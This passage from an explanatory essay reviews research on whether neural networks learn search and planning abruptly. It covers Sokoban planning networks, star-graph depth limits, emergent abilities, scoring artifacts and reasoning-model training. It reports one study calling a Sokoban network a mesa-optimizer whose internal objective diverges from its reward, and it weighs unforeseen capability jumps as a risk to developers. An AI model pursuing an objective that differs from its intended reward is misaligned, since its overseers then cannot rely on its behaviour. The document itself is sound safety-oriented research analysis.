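Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss for the first six sizes of the Pythia language models followed a power law with α of about 0.083. If the model of separate skills is right, the most useful skill would account for about 8 per cent of the removable loss and the hundredth most useful for about 0.05 per cent, so most jumps would be far too small to see.

However, the evidence that language models learn in separate pieces is weak. For a few individual words, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most words draws on many skills at once. They concede that gradual learning throughout might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run for each size. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a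 scaling law can summarize what happens without fully explaining its cause. A smooth curve could come from thousands of hidden jumps or from gradual learning.

It is also uncertain when each skill will be learned. The quantization model assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its rarity. With α at 0.4, the hundredth skill would take about 630 times as long as the first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how steeply the loss falls with more training steps. The paper also presents the Domino model, which predicts that the hundredth skill is learned only 100 times as late as the first when training uses certain common methods for adjusting the step size.

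The quantization model counts against a late, dramatic jump, because if search were useful on a large share of the training examples, the network should learn it early. Search could arrive late and still produce a large drop in the loss only if it were unusually hard to learn, perhaps because it required a large leap. The model leaves out this possibility because it treats skills as independent and orders them only by how often they are useful.

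A language model could also learn to search late in training because ordinary training on text penalizes poor planning only lightly. A skill that accounts for only 0.1 per cent of the loss could still be extremely valuable to someone trying to design a drug or break into a computer. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against the model having learned to search abruptly.

### Is search one skill or a staircase?

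Search is in some ways like a product of several abilities. To plan, a network has to represent a goal, generate possible actions, predict their results and identify which results bring it closer to the goal. If any of these fails completely, so does the plan. If the network had to learn all four abilities together from a very weak start, we would expect a long plateau followed by a rapid rise.

But most of these parts are useful without the others. A language model that can predict the results of actions will be better at continuing a story, even if it never plans. The chess network Leela has heuristics that often find a good move without looking ahead. Looking ahead also comes in degrees. A network that can find routes two corridors long will solve some mazes, and it will solve a few more once it can find routes of three.

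The ability to accept new goals is a better candidate for a large leap. A network trained for a single goal may gain little from machinery that could handle other goals, and a representation of the goal has no effect until the rest of the planner uses it. Even so, training on varied goals could let the network learn this ability in smaller steps, because a planner that handles two kinds of goal is more useful than one that handles only one.

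If search is indivisible, a network's checkpoints from training should fail on short and long problems alike until the whole skill appears. If it is learned in stages, they should solve one-step problems before two-step problems, and handle a few familiar goals before new ones.

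## When small networks learn to search, does the skill arrive all at once?

The most direct evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to find the search inside them and work out when it appeared. The most closely studied case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The levels in these studies have an open area of eight by eight squares, with four boxes and four targets.

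### How a Sokoban network plans

The studies use a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory includes 96 grids laid out like the board, each with one number per square. Three layers update these numbers, mostly using the numbers on neighbouring squares, and the network runs all three layers three times before every move. It can therefore learn a subroutine once and reuse it, which an ordinary transformer can't do within a single pass.

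DRC learns by reinforcement learning. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. It gets no model of the game and no search program.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the 96 grids store planned paths. For example, a high number on one square of a "right" grid represents a plan to push a box right from that square. Paths grow one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and are more likely to continue straight than to turn. When a path runs into a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases its last few squares, so another route can grow instead.

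Rival routes also suppress each other. Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear in the memory at first, but the slightly stronger one soon erases the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" grids, both routes remained in the memory.

These plans control what the network does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's memory to make it plan the long one. Altering the memory in the last layer worked 98.8 per cent of the time for the player's route and 80.6 per cent for a box's route. Random changes of similar size worked 27.8 per cent of the time for the player's route and 4.1 per cent for a box's.

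It is less clear whether this counts as search in the narrow sense. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found no place where the network stored a value for each plan, and so concluded with low confidence that it doesn't. The later study found something close to such a value in the strength of the competing paths. But the network compares fragments of paths where they meet, rather than completing several plans and then choosing the best.

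The 2025 paper also calls the network a mesa-optimizer and argues that its objective differs slightly from the reward. The reward penalizes every move, but the numbers in the path grids don't measure a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because it completes that path first. When the researchers gave it two partial paths, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one.

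### When the planning appeared

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for 2,000 million steps and used saved checkpoints to find when rival routes began to compete. For the first 10 million steps, the weights responsible for this competition were close to zero. Between 10 and 19 million steps, each direction began to reinforce itself and suppress the others. The change took less than 0.5 per cent of the training run.

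This looks like a sudden jump, but the measure behind it exaggerates how sudden it was. It is

(s − c)/(|s| + |c|),

where s is the average weight connecting each direction to itself and c is the average weight connecting it to the others. The result is +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small they are. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score +1, and so do weights of 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values the network reached by the end. The measure therefore shows when the weights acquired the right signs. The mechanism itself kept growing stronger for the rest of the run.

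The fraction of the run that these 9 million steps take up also depends on how long the researchers chose to train. They would be 3.6 per cent of the 250 million steps that Bush and colleagues used, but 18 per cent of a run that stopped at 50 million. They amount to 75,000 levels at 120 moves per level, the limit in most of the 2024 study's tests.

Most of the network's improvement in scores also came early in training. *Thinker* (2023), which compares DRC with another planning system, reports that the original DRC agent solved 80 per cent of levels after 20 million steps and 93 per cent after 50 million. These figures come from a different training run and begin just after the change in the weights, so they can't show whether the solve rate jumped when the weights changed or had been climbing since the first few million steps.

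A better test of planning is whether the network performs better when researchers make it wait before its first move while it continues to update its memory. In the run that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024, a clear benefit appeared within 70 million steps. It kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network no longer needed the extra time for those.

Every million steps for the first 50 million, Bush and colleagues measured how accurately a probe could read the network's plans and how many more levels the network solved when it first waited five steps. The two were strongly correlated, and waiting helped reliably only once the plans were fairly well formed. So there may be a threshold below which a partial planner gains little from more computation. But both quantities tend to rise during training, so the correlation doesn't show that either jumped.

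Sokoban rewards networks that can plan only a little in other ways. A network that can plan a path of two squares can already put some boxes on their targets, and it earns a point for each. Rewarding small improvements like this should make learning gradual, and the results fit this fairly well. The basic mechanism formed early and quickly, but the network took far longer to plan well on hard levels.

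### Planning with no credit for partial success

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests search on a star graph, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The network receives a shuffled list of connections, the centre and a target at the end of one branch. It must name the first point on the way to the target without writing down any intermediate steps.

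Suppose the centre is 7 and the three branches are 7–4–9–2, 7–1–8–5 and 7–3–6–10. If the target is 5, the network can work backwards from 5 to 8 and from 8 to 1, so the answer is 1. If it gets only as far as 8, it still has to guess between 4, 1 and 3, so a partial solution does no better than chance, as in the parity tasks.

The researchers first trained transformers with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters, making 500 passes through 100,000 graphs. Each network saw branches of only one length. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives the right answer one time in three when there are three branches. Its accuracy then stayed at that level for a while. On some tasks, accuracy on new graphs later rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. On others, the network memorized its training graphs and never did better than guessing on new ones.

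The second outcome resembles grokking that stopped after the network memorized its training data, before it learned to generalize. Longer training might have changed this, and so might weight decay, which the researchers didn't use for this network. But they did randomly switch off neurons during training, which had a similar effect to weight decay in the experiments on modular addition.

The transformer succeeded with branches of length 3, as long as there were no more than five of them, and always failed at length 4. Networks with up to 32 layers, eight attention heads or four times the width did no better. Large language models got only a little further:

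| Model | Preparation for the task | Greatest depth with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 training graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10,000 training graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 10,000 training graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 training graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 2,000 training graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 training graphs | 5 |
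| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

These limits are approximate. The larger models received far less training on the task, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might have raised GPT-4o's limit. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its result comes from prompting alone, with its written reasoning switched off.

With the standard settings, every trained model either nearly mastered the branch lengths it had trained on or did little better than guessing. On Xu and colleagues' scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, each model scored either at least 0.96 or at most 0.08. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters failed at length 4 with two branches but succeeded with three, four, five and ten. Whether a model finds the method seems to depend partly on luck.

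GPT-5.4, which had no special training, declined more gradually. Without examples, its average score fell from 0.96 at length 3 to 0.86, 0.46 and 0.19 at the next three lengths. This suggests that the all-or-nothing results come from how the other models were trained, and that planning ability can come in degrees.

The models also had more trouble finding the method than using it. None of them could learn from examples of length 6, but some that had learned at length 5 did better than chance on graphs up to length 8. When the researchers instead trained language models to write out the path backwards, the models learned to handle 20 steps within about 20 training updates. The small transformer reached length 6 on two-branch graphs after it learned to write out the steps and the researchers then gradually removed them.

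### Learning the same search in stages

A network that can trace three connections along a branch needs only to repeat the same operation once more to trace four. Training on a mixture of short and long problems should therefore help, and it seems to have done so in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues. According to Xu and colleagues, the small transformers in that study were trained on a range of depths and learned to look at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly, without writing out intermediate steps.

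The two studies differ in more than their range of depths, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the gap between 3 steps and 15 is large, and the theory of leap complexity would predict it. The second assumption in the argument for a sudden jump, that partial search brings little benefit, may hold when a network trains only on hard problems but fail when it also trains on easy ones.

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how a network learns in stages. The network explores a hidden tree in which every branching point has k branches. It sees only the point it has reached and whether that point is a branching point, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up, and it receives a reward only if it reaches the goal. Repeating a move ends the attempt.

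The natural solution is depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end, backs up and tries the next. A simplified transformer with two attention heads can do this. One head finds the branches already tried from the current position and makes the network less likely to choose them again. The other makes the network back up from a dead end and makes it less likely to back up from a branching point. Once the network has tried every branch from that point, the first head suppresses them all so strongly that backing up becomes the best remaining choice.

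Yang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can produce this mechanism from a network whose weights all start at zero. Training begins with trees of depth 1, where every branch leads straight to a dead end or the goal. The network learns to back out of dead ends and not to repeat itself. But it never has to back out of a fully explored branching point, because the only branching point is the root, which has nothing above it.

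This gap sharply lowers the network's performance on deeper trees. The network finds the goal only if it happens to choose the right branch at every level except the last, so its chance of success on a tree of depth l with k branches at each node is roughly 1/k^(l−1). With three branches and a depth of 4, that is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent.

In the second stage, the network trains on trees of depth 2, and the researchers adjust only the weights that discourage it from repeating moves. It learns to back out of finished branching points and can then search much deeper trees than it trained on almost perfectly. In a small experiment with three branches, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 updates for the first stage and 49,600 for the second, then tested the network on trees up to depth 4. The results broadly matched the theory.

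One missing behaviour therefore made the difference between poor performance at many depths and nearly perfect performance, much as the argument for a sudden jump supposes. But success on deep trees could jump even if the network learned that behaviour gradually, because the network has to get it right many times in a row, as with a ten-step plan that earns credit only when every step is right. In a tree of depth 4 with three branches at every branching point, depth-first search backs out of an average of 18 finished branching points before it reaches the goal, compared with an average of one in a tree of depth 2.

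| Chance of backing out correctly each time | Success when a search needs this once | Success when a search needs this 18 times |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 83 per cent |

The proof is about a network designed for this task. The researchers set most of its attention weights to zero in advance, leaving only those that depth-first search needs, and chose the order of the lessons. The proof shows that training can assemble a search procedure from rewards alone, but not how likely this is in an ordinary transformer.

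### How narrow each search is

All these networks learned to repeat a simple step, which is why their methods often work on larger problems than those in their training.

| Task | Network and length of training | How search developed |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (Taufeeque and colleagues) | DRC, 1.29 million parameters, 2,000 million steps | Competition between routes formed at 10–19 million steps, then strengthened |
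| Sokoban (Bush and colleagues) | DRC, 250 million steps | Readable plans and the benefit of waiting developed together in the first 50 million |
| Star graphs (Xu and colleagues) | Transformer, 1.6 million parameters, 500 passes through 100,000 graphs | Abruptly after a plateau, or not at all |
| Hidden trees (Yang and colleagues) | Two-head transformer, 50,600 updates | Backing out of dead ends first, then out of finished branching points |

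The Sokoban network is the most flexible. Bush and colleagues found that it still formed sensible plans on boards with five or six boxes, and that it replanned when a new wall blocked its route. With a different output stage, it can also solve boards much larger than those it trained on. But on very large boards, its planned paths fade after 10 to 15 squares, and it could solve certain boards only after the researchers strengthened some of its weights.

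Each new board has its targets in different places, so the network is retargetable in the limited way that A* is within a maze. But its goal is always to put boxes on targets. Someone could perhaps get it to arrange the boxes in a line by marking targets in a line, but couldn't use it to keep the boxes as far apart as possible. The other networks are even narrower. The small transformer only finds the first step through a star graph, and Yang and colleagues' network only looks for the goal in a tree.

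None of these studies shows a learned search transferring to another kind of problem. The small networks could hardly be tested for this, because a network built to take in a Sokoban board cannot take a list of connections as input. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but it had learned to plan separately from the Sokoban network. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

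Language models could take such a test, because they can read a description of almost any problem. Xu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only on star graphs, so we don't know whether the training also made the models better at other tasks, such as planning a journey. The closest evidence of transfer in these studies is in the opposite direction, from other material to star graphs. GPT-5.4 could look several steps ahead in a star graph without fine-tuning on the task, so it had presumably picked up some of that ability from its earlier training.

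## Do language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow?

Small networks can learn a search procedure abruptly if training doesn't reward them for learning only part of it. The third assumption in the argument for a sudden jump is that large models learn abruptly too. The best-known evidence for this is a set of tasks that smaller language models fail and larger ones suddenly manage.

### Tasks that only the larger models could do

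*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of these tasks. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

On a test made up mostly of three-digit addition and subtraction, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. On Word in Context, where a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

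Performance on Word in Context jumps between a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and one almost nine times as large. Wei and colleagues' graph has no model in between, so it can't show whether the ability would have appeared in one step or grown steadily. Its horizontal axis is also logarithmic, which makes a late rise look steeper, as it does in graphs of grokking.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues report that the ability to answer MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, appeared at 70 billion parameters in one family of models, 175 billion in GPT-3 and 280 billion in a third family, though on different selections of subjects. A later model with 13 billion parameters beat the largest GPT-3 on this exam because it was trained on more text, which was also better filtered.

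### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and an answer earns credit only when all L tokens are right, the model's accuracy is roughly

p^L.

This assumes that errors are independent, which isn't quite true, but the formula reproduces the published curves fairly well.

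The ten-step plan described earlier was a mild case of this. Suppose instead that a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task about 0.5 per cent of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of completing the task |
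|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 10 | 0.001 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 5 | 0.5 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 2.5 | 8 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 1 | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.5 | 60 per cent |

The model in each row makes about half as many mistakes as the one above it. A researcher who counts wrong steps sees steady progress, while one who counts completed tasks sees almost nothing for the first two rows and then a rapid rise. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On a test of 100 tasks, the model with 90 per cent accuracy has about a 60 per cent chance of completing none and so seeming to lack the ability altogether.

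GPT-3's arithmetic fits this explanation. According to Wei and colleagues, three-digit sums became possible at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion, as one would expect if accuracy on each digit rose gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by rescoring GPT-3's answers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump in four-digit addition became a smooth improvement. Even the smallest models did better than chance under the strict score once they were tested on many more questions.

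Multiple-choice questions have a threshold too, because a model earns credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 24 to 26 per cent while the other three options share the rest equally, the score on the question goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored another family of models with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, and the jumps in that family's performance disappeared.

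They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scores, multiple choice or exact match with the right answer. This tally is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because it can't show that the scores caused the jumps. BIG-Bench also has nearly 90,000 combinations of task, score and model family, so a few sharp rises would probably appear by chance.

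Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created apparent jumps by changing how they scored networks that classify images. These networks normally improve smoothly with size, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when a set of several images counted as correct only if the network got all of them right.

### When the strict score is the one that matters

Often only complete success is useful. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a plan that fails at its fortieth step may achieve nothing. In the 50-step example, the model with 99 per cent accuracy makes on average only 4.5 fewer mistakes per attempt than the model with 90 per cent, but it often finishes work that the other almost never does. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model arguably depends on what people want from it.

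*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that appears abruptly only under right-or-wrong scoring should still count as emergent. For the argument about learned search, a jump that appears only under such scoring is not evidence that a network learned anything abruptly, but it could still catch developers unprepared if they track only completed tasks.

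An ability can also appear suddenly in a model that hasn't changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. This is a small capability overhang, meaning an ability that went unused until people found a better way to prompt the model. Size also mattered, since Wei and colleagues report that asking for written reasoning helped with multi-step problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters.

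Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection about scoring. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps. It doesn't explain why the individual steps of a solution become better than chance, and some of the jumps were on tasks that don't require multiple steps, such as Word in Context. Researchers still disagree about how many of the jumps are genuine, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes their suddenness as contested.

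### A threshold in the loss

Performance on some tasks stays at chance for a long time, even when measured with a smooth score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints from each model on 12 sets of questions. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

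Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two broad exams and two collections of math word problems, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. A small model trained for long enough can reach the same loss as a larger one, which may explain why the size at which an ability appears varies so much between model families.

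Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams. The average probability that the models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve before then, but not because the models had learned any answers. With four options, a model that always gives each one a probability of 25 per cent has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

A model that picks one of four options at random with full confidence gets a Brier score of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. It can halve that average to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, and none of Du's models did better than 0.75 before the threshold. A smooth curve under the Brier score therefore isn't always a sign of gradually increasing skill. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes more generally that what a score implies about mastery of the task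 matters as much as the score's mathematical form.

Scores on all four sets began to climb gradually once the loss fell below the threshold of 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored only the exams, so strict scoring could still account for some of the delay on the word problems, where a model has to get several steps right. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

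The flat stretch might be the result of two opposite trends cancelling out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily. If accuracy on the easy half of a test rises from 25 to 35 per cent while accuracy on the hard half falls from 25 to 15 per cent, the average stays at 25. When both halves later improve together, the average rises sharply, although the models were already changing during the plateau.

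### Better odds in larger models

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model of each size, because training a large model many times would cost too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

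At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the average score and the share of successful copies rose much more gradually.

Suppose four models of increasing size have chances of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of learning a skill, and that a model scores 90 per cent if it learns the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Over many training runs, the average score rises evenly with size, from 18 to 36, 54 and 72 per cent. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90 per cent, at a size that depends on luck. There is also a 39 per cent chance that a model will fail to learn the skill when a smaller one has learned it.

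Strict scoring didn't create the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured each model's loss on the token it predicted worst, a measure that changes smoothly as a model improves, and the copies still formed two groups. So they disagree with both sides of the earlier debate. In their view, the difference between a model that has the skill and one that lacks it is real, but the size at which the skill seems to appear is often just the size at which success becomes more likely than failure.

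No copy could add the longer numbers until the models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads in each layer, and successful copies appeared as soon as they did. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer also can't solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, however researchers score it. But training may not find the solution even when a model has enough layers. In the star-graph experiments, networks with 32 layers could search no deeper than networks with 8.

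To test the idea on larger models, Zhao and colleagues took two models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset their last layers to random parameters and continued training them on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25 per cent or higher. The copies near zero had failed to answer in the required format, so the experiment tested a much simpler skill than reasoning. Resetting the last layers also takes less compute than training from the beginning but is only a substitute for it.

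If planning ability also depends on the random seed, a model could learn to search at a much smaller size than most models do. A developer whose last three models couldn't plan would have less reason to be confident that a fourth of the same size couldn't either.

### Abrupt changes within one run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints to connect changes within a training run to differences between model sizes. They examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of each 143,000-step run.

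In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct number stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, less than 1 per cent of the run apart. Because probability is a smooth measure, strict scoring can't explain this jump. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Someone who compared only the finished models would have seen the ability emerge with size, although the larger models were making the same jump earlier and more reliably.

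The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could already do nearly everything else the task required.

This is good evidence that abrupt learning happens in language models trained on ordinary text, and that it persists as they grow, at least up to 410 million parameters. It gives less support to the idea that search would arrive late in a large model's training. If search followed the same pattern, larger models would tend to acquire it sooner, when they had fewer other skills for it to combine with. The skills in this study were elementary, though, and a harder one could still come late. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to more sophisticated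 skills or to models with more than a billion parameters.

A further experiment shows why larger models might still have long plateaus. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was no more complicated. When the researchers steered the networks' attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Planning also requires picking out a few relevant facts from a long description, so it may be hard to learn for the same reason. But networks with more attention heads learned faster, which would help a large model.

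In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They used five seeds and up to 600 epochs. Around epochs 230 to 250, several statistics about the model's words changed abruptly and together, although the loss did not change unusually. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspellings peaked and then collapsed.

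The agreement between these measures doesn't rule out an effect of scoring, although Hong and Hong argue that it does. All of the measures depend on sorting the output into correct and incorrect words, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. A steady improvement in predicting letters would therefore produce a delayed rise in correct longer words, much as a steady improvement in predicting digits does in four-digit sums. The measures would then change together because they all use this threshold.

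The best evidence about a single training run of a large model still comes from the 32-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues trained. Its exam scores stayed flat for a long time, then rose gradually from one checkpoint to the next. The checkpoints were 43 billion tokens apart, a little under 2 per cent of the run, which is close enough to show that the overall score didn't jump. But an average over dozens of exam subjects, like an average loss, can hide jumps in single skills.

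## Did language models learn to search suddenly when trained to reason?

Ordinary training on text gives a model little reward for planning. Since 2024, developers have added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems. The resulting "reasoning models" try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. They are the closest real example of networks learning a broad search ability in training.

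### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program then grades only the answer, giving a reward of 1 if a mathematics answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

A common version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer against the rest of the group:

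advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from, so the method can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

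*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied this training on the number game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a model might try 30 + 4 − 3, check the result of 31 against the target and abandon that attempt. It might then work backwards from 32. Since 32 is 8 × 4, it needs to make 8 from the other three numbers, which it can do with 30 − 25 + 3.

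This is search even in the narrow sense, because the model generates a candidate and then evaluates it. It is also retargetable, since the same steps work for a target of 50. The problem and the steps are both text, so the procedure isn't limited to number games.

### Steps and slopes in R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known published run. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, meaning one that had only been through pretraining. It applied GRPO without first showing the model examples of good reasoning. In each of the run's 10,400 steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

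The resulting model, R1-Zero, got 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, up from 15.6 per cent at the start of training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised this to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, reaching thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek reports an "aha moment" in an intermediate version of the model. Partway through an algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its work. DeepSeek links this to a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait". Most of DeepSeek's other measurements changed more gradually.

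| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Length of answers | Rose steadily, with a jump at step 8,200 |
| Ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "check" | Rose gradually, to five to seven times the initial count |
| The word "wait" | Almost absent at first, occasional at steps 4,000–7,000, then spikes after step 8,000 |
| Accuracy on the three easiest levels of the MATH test | Quickly reached 90–95 per cent and stayed there |
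| Accuracy on the hardest level | Rose from about 55 to 90 per cent |

DeepSeek caused the clearest jump when it raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. It attributes a jump in both accuracy and answer length to this change. The spikes in the use of "wait" began at about the same time. Longer answers have room for more words, so the higher limit may account for part of the spikes.

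Progress looks more gradual in the rest of the run, as the staircase theory would predict for training that mixes easy and hard problems. Even a little checking helps with an easy problem, so the model earned rewards for checking long before it could solve the hardest problems. But the whole run took about 198 hours, so people who saw only the models before and after it would have seen a leap in just over eight days.

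### Self-correction came before the reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH. Without any reinforcement learning, the model already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested corrected themselves too. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it.

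Liu and colleagues also found a reason for answers to grow longer that is unrelated to better reasoning. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.001 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets 0.0001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division and a related one, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

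A later study, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 of the reinforcement-learning runs it examined, the base model almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across these runs, yet the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. One model went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent while writing "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens, though its starting score was low partly because the prompt didn't suit it. Other phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" didn't replace "wait".

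Usually, the word came from training data. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a late stage of pretraining that included examples of written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it to a peak of 17.

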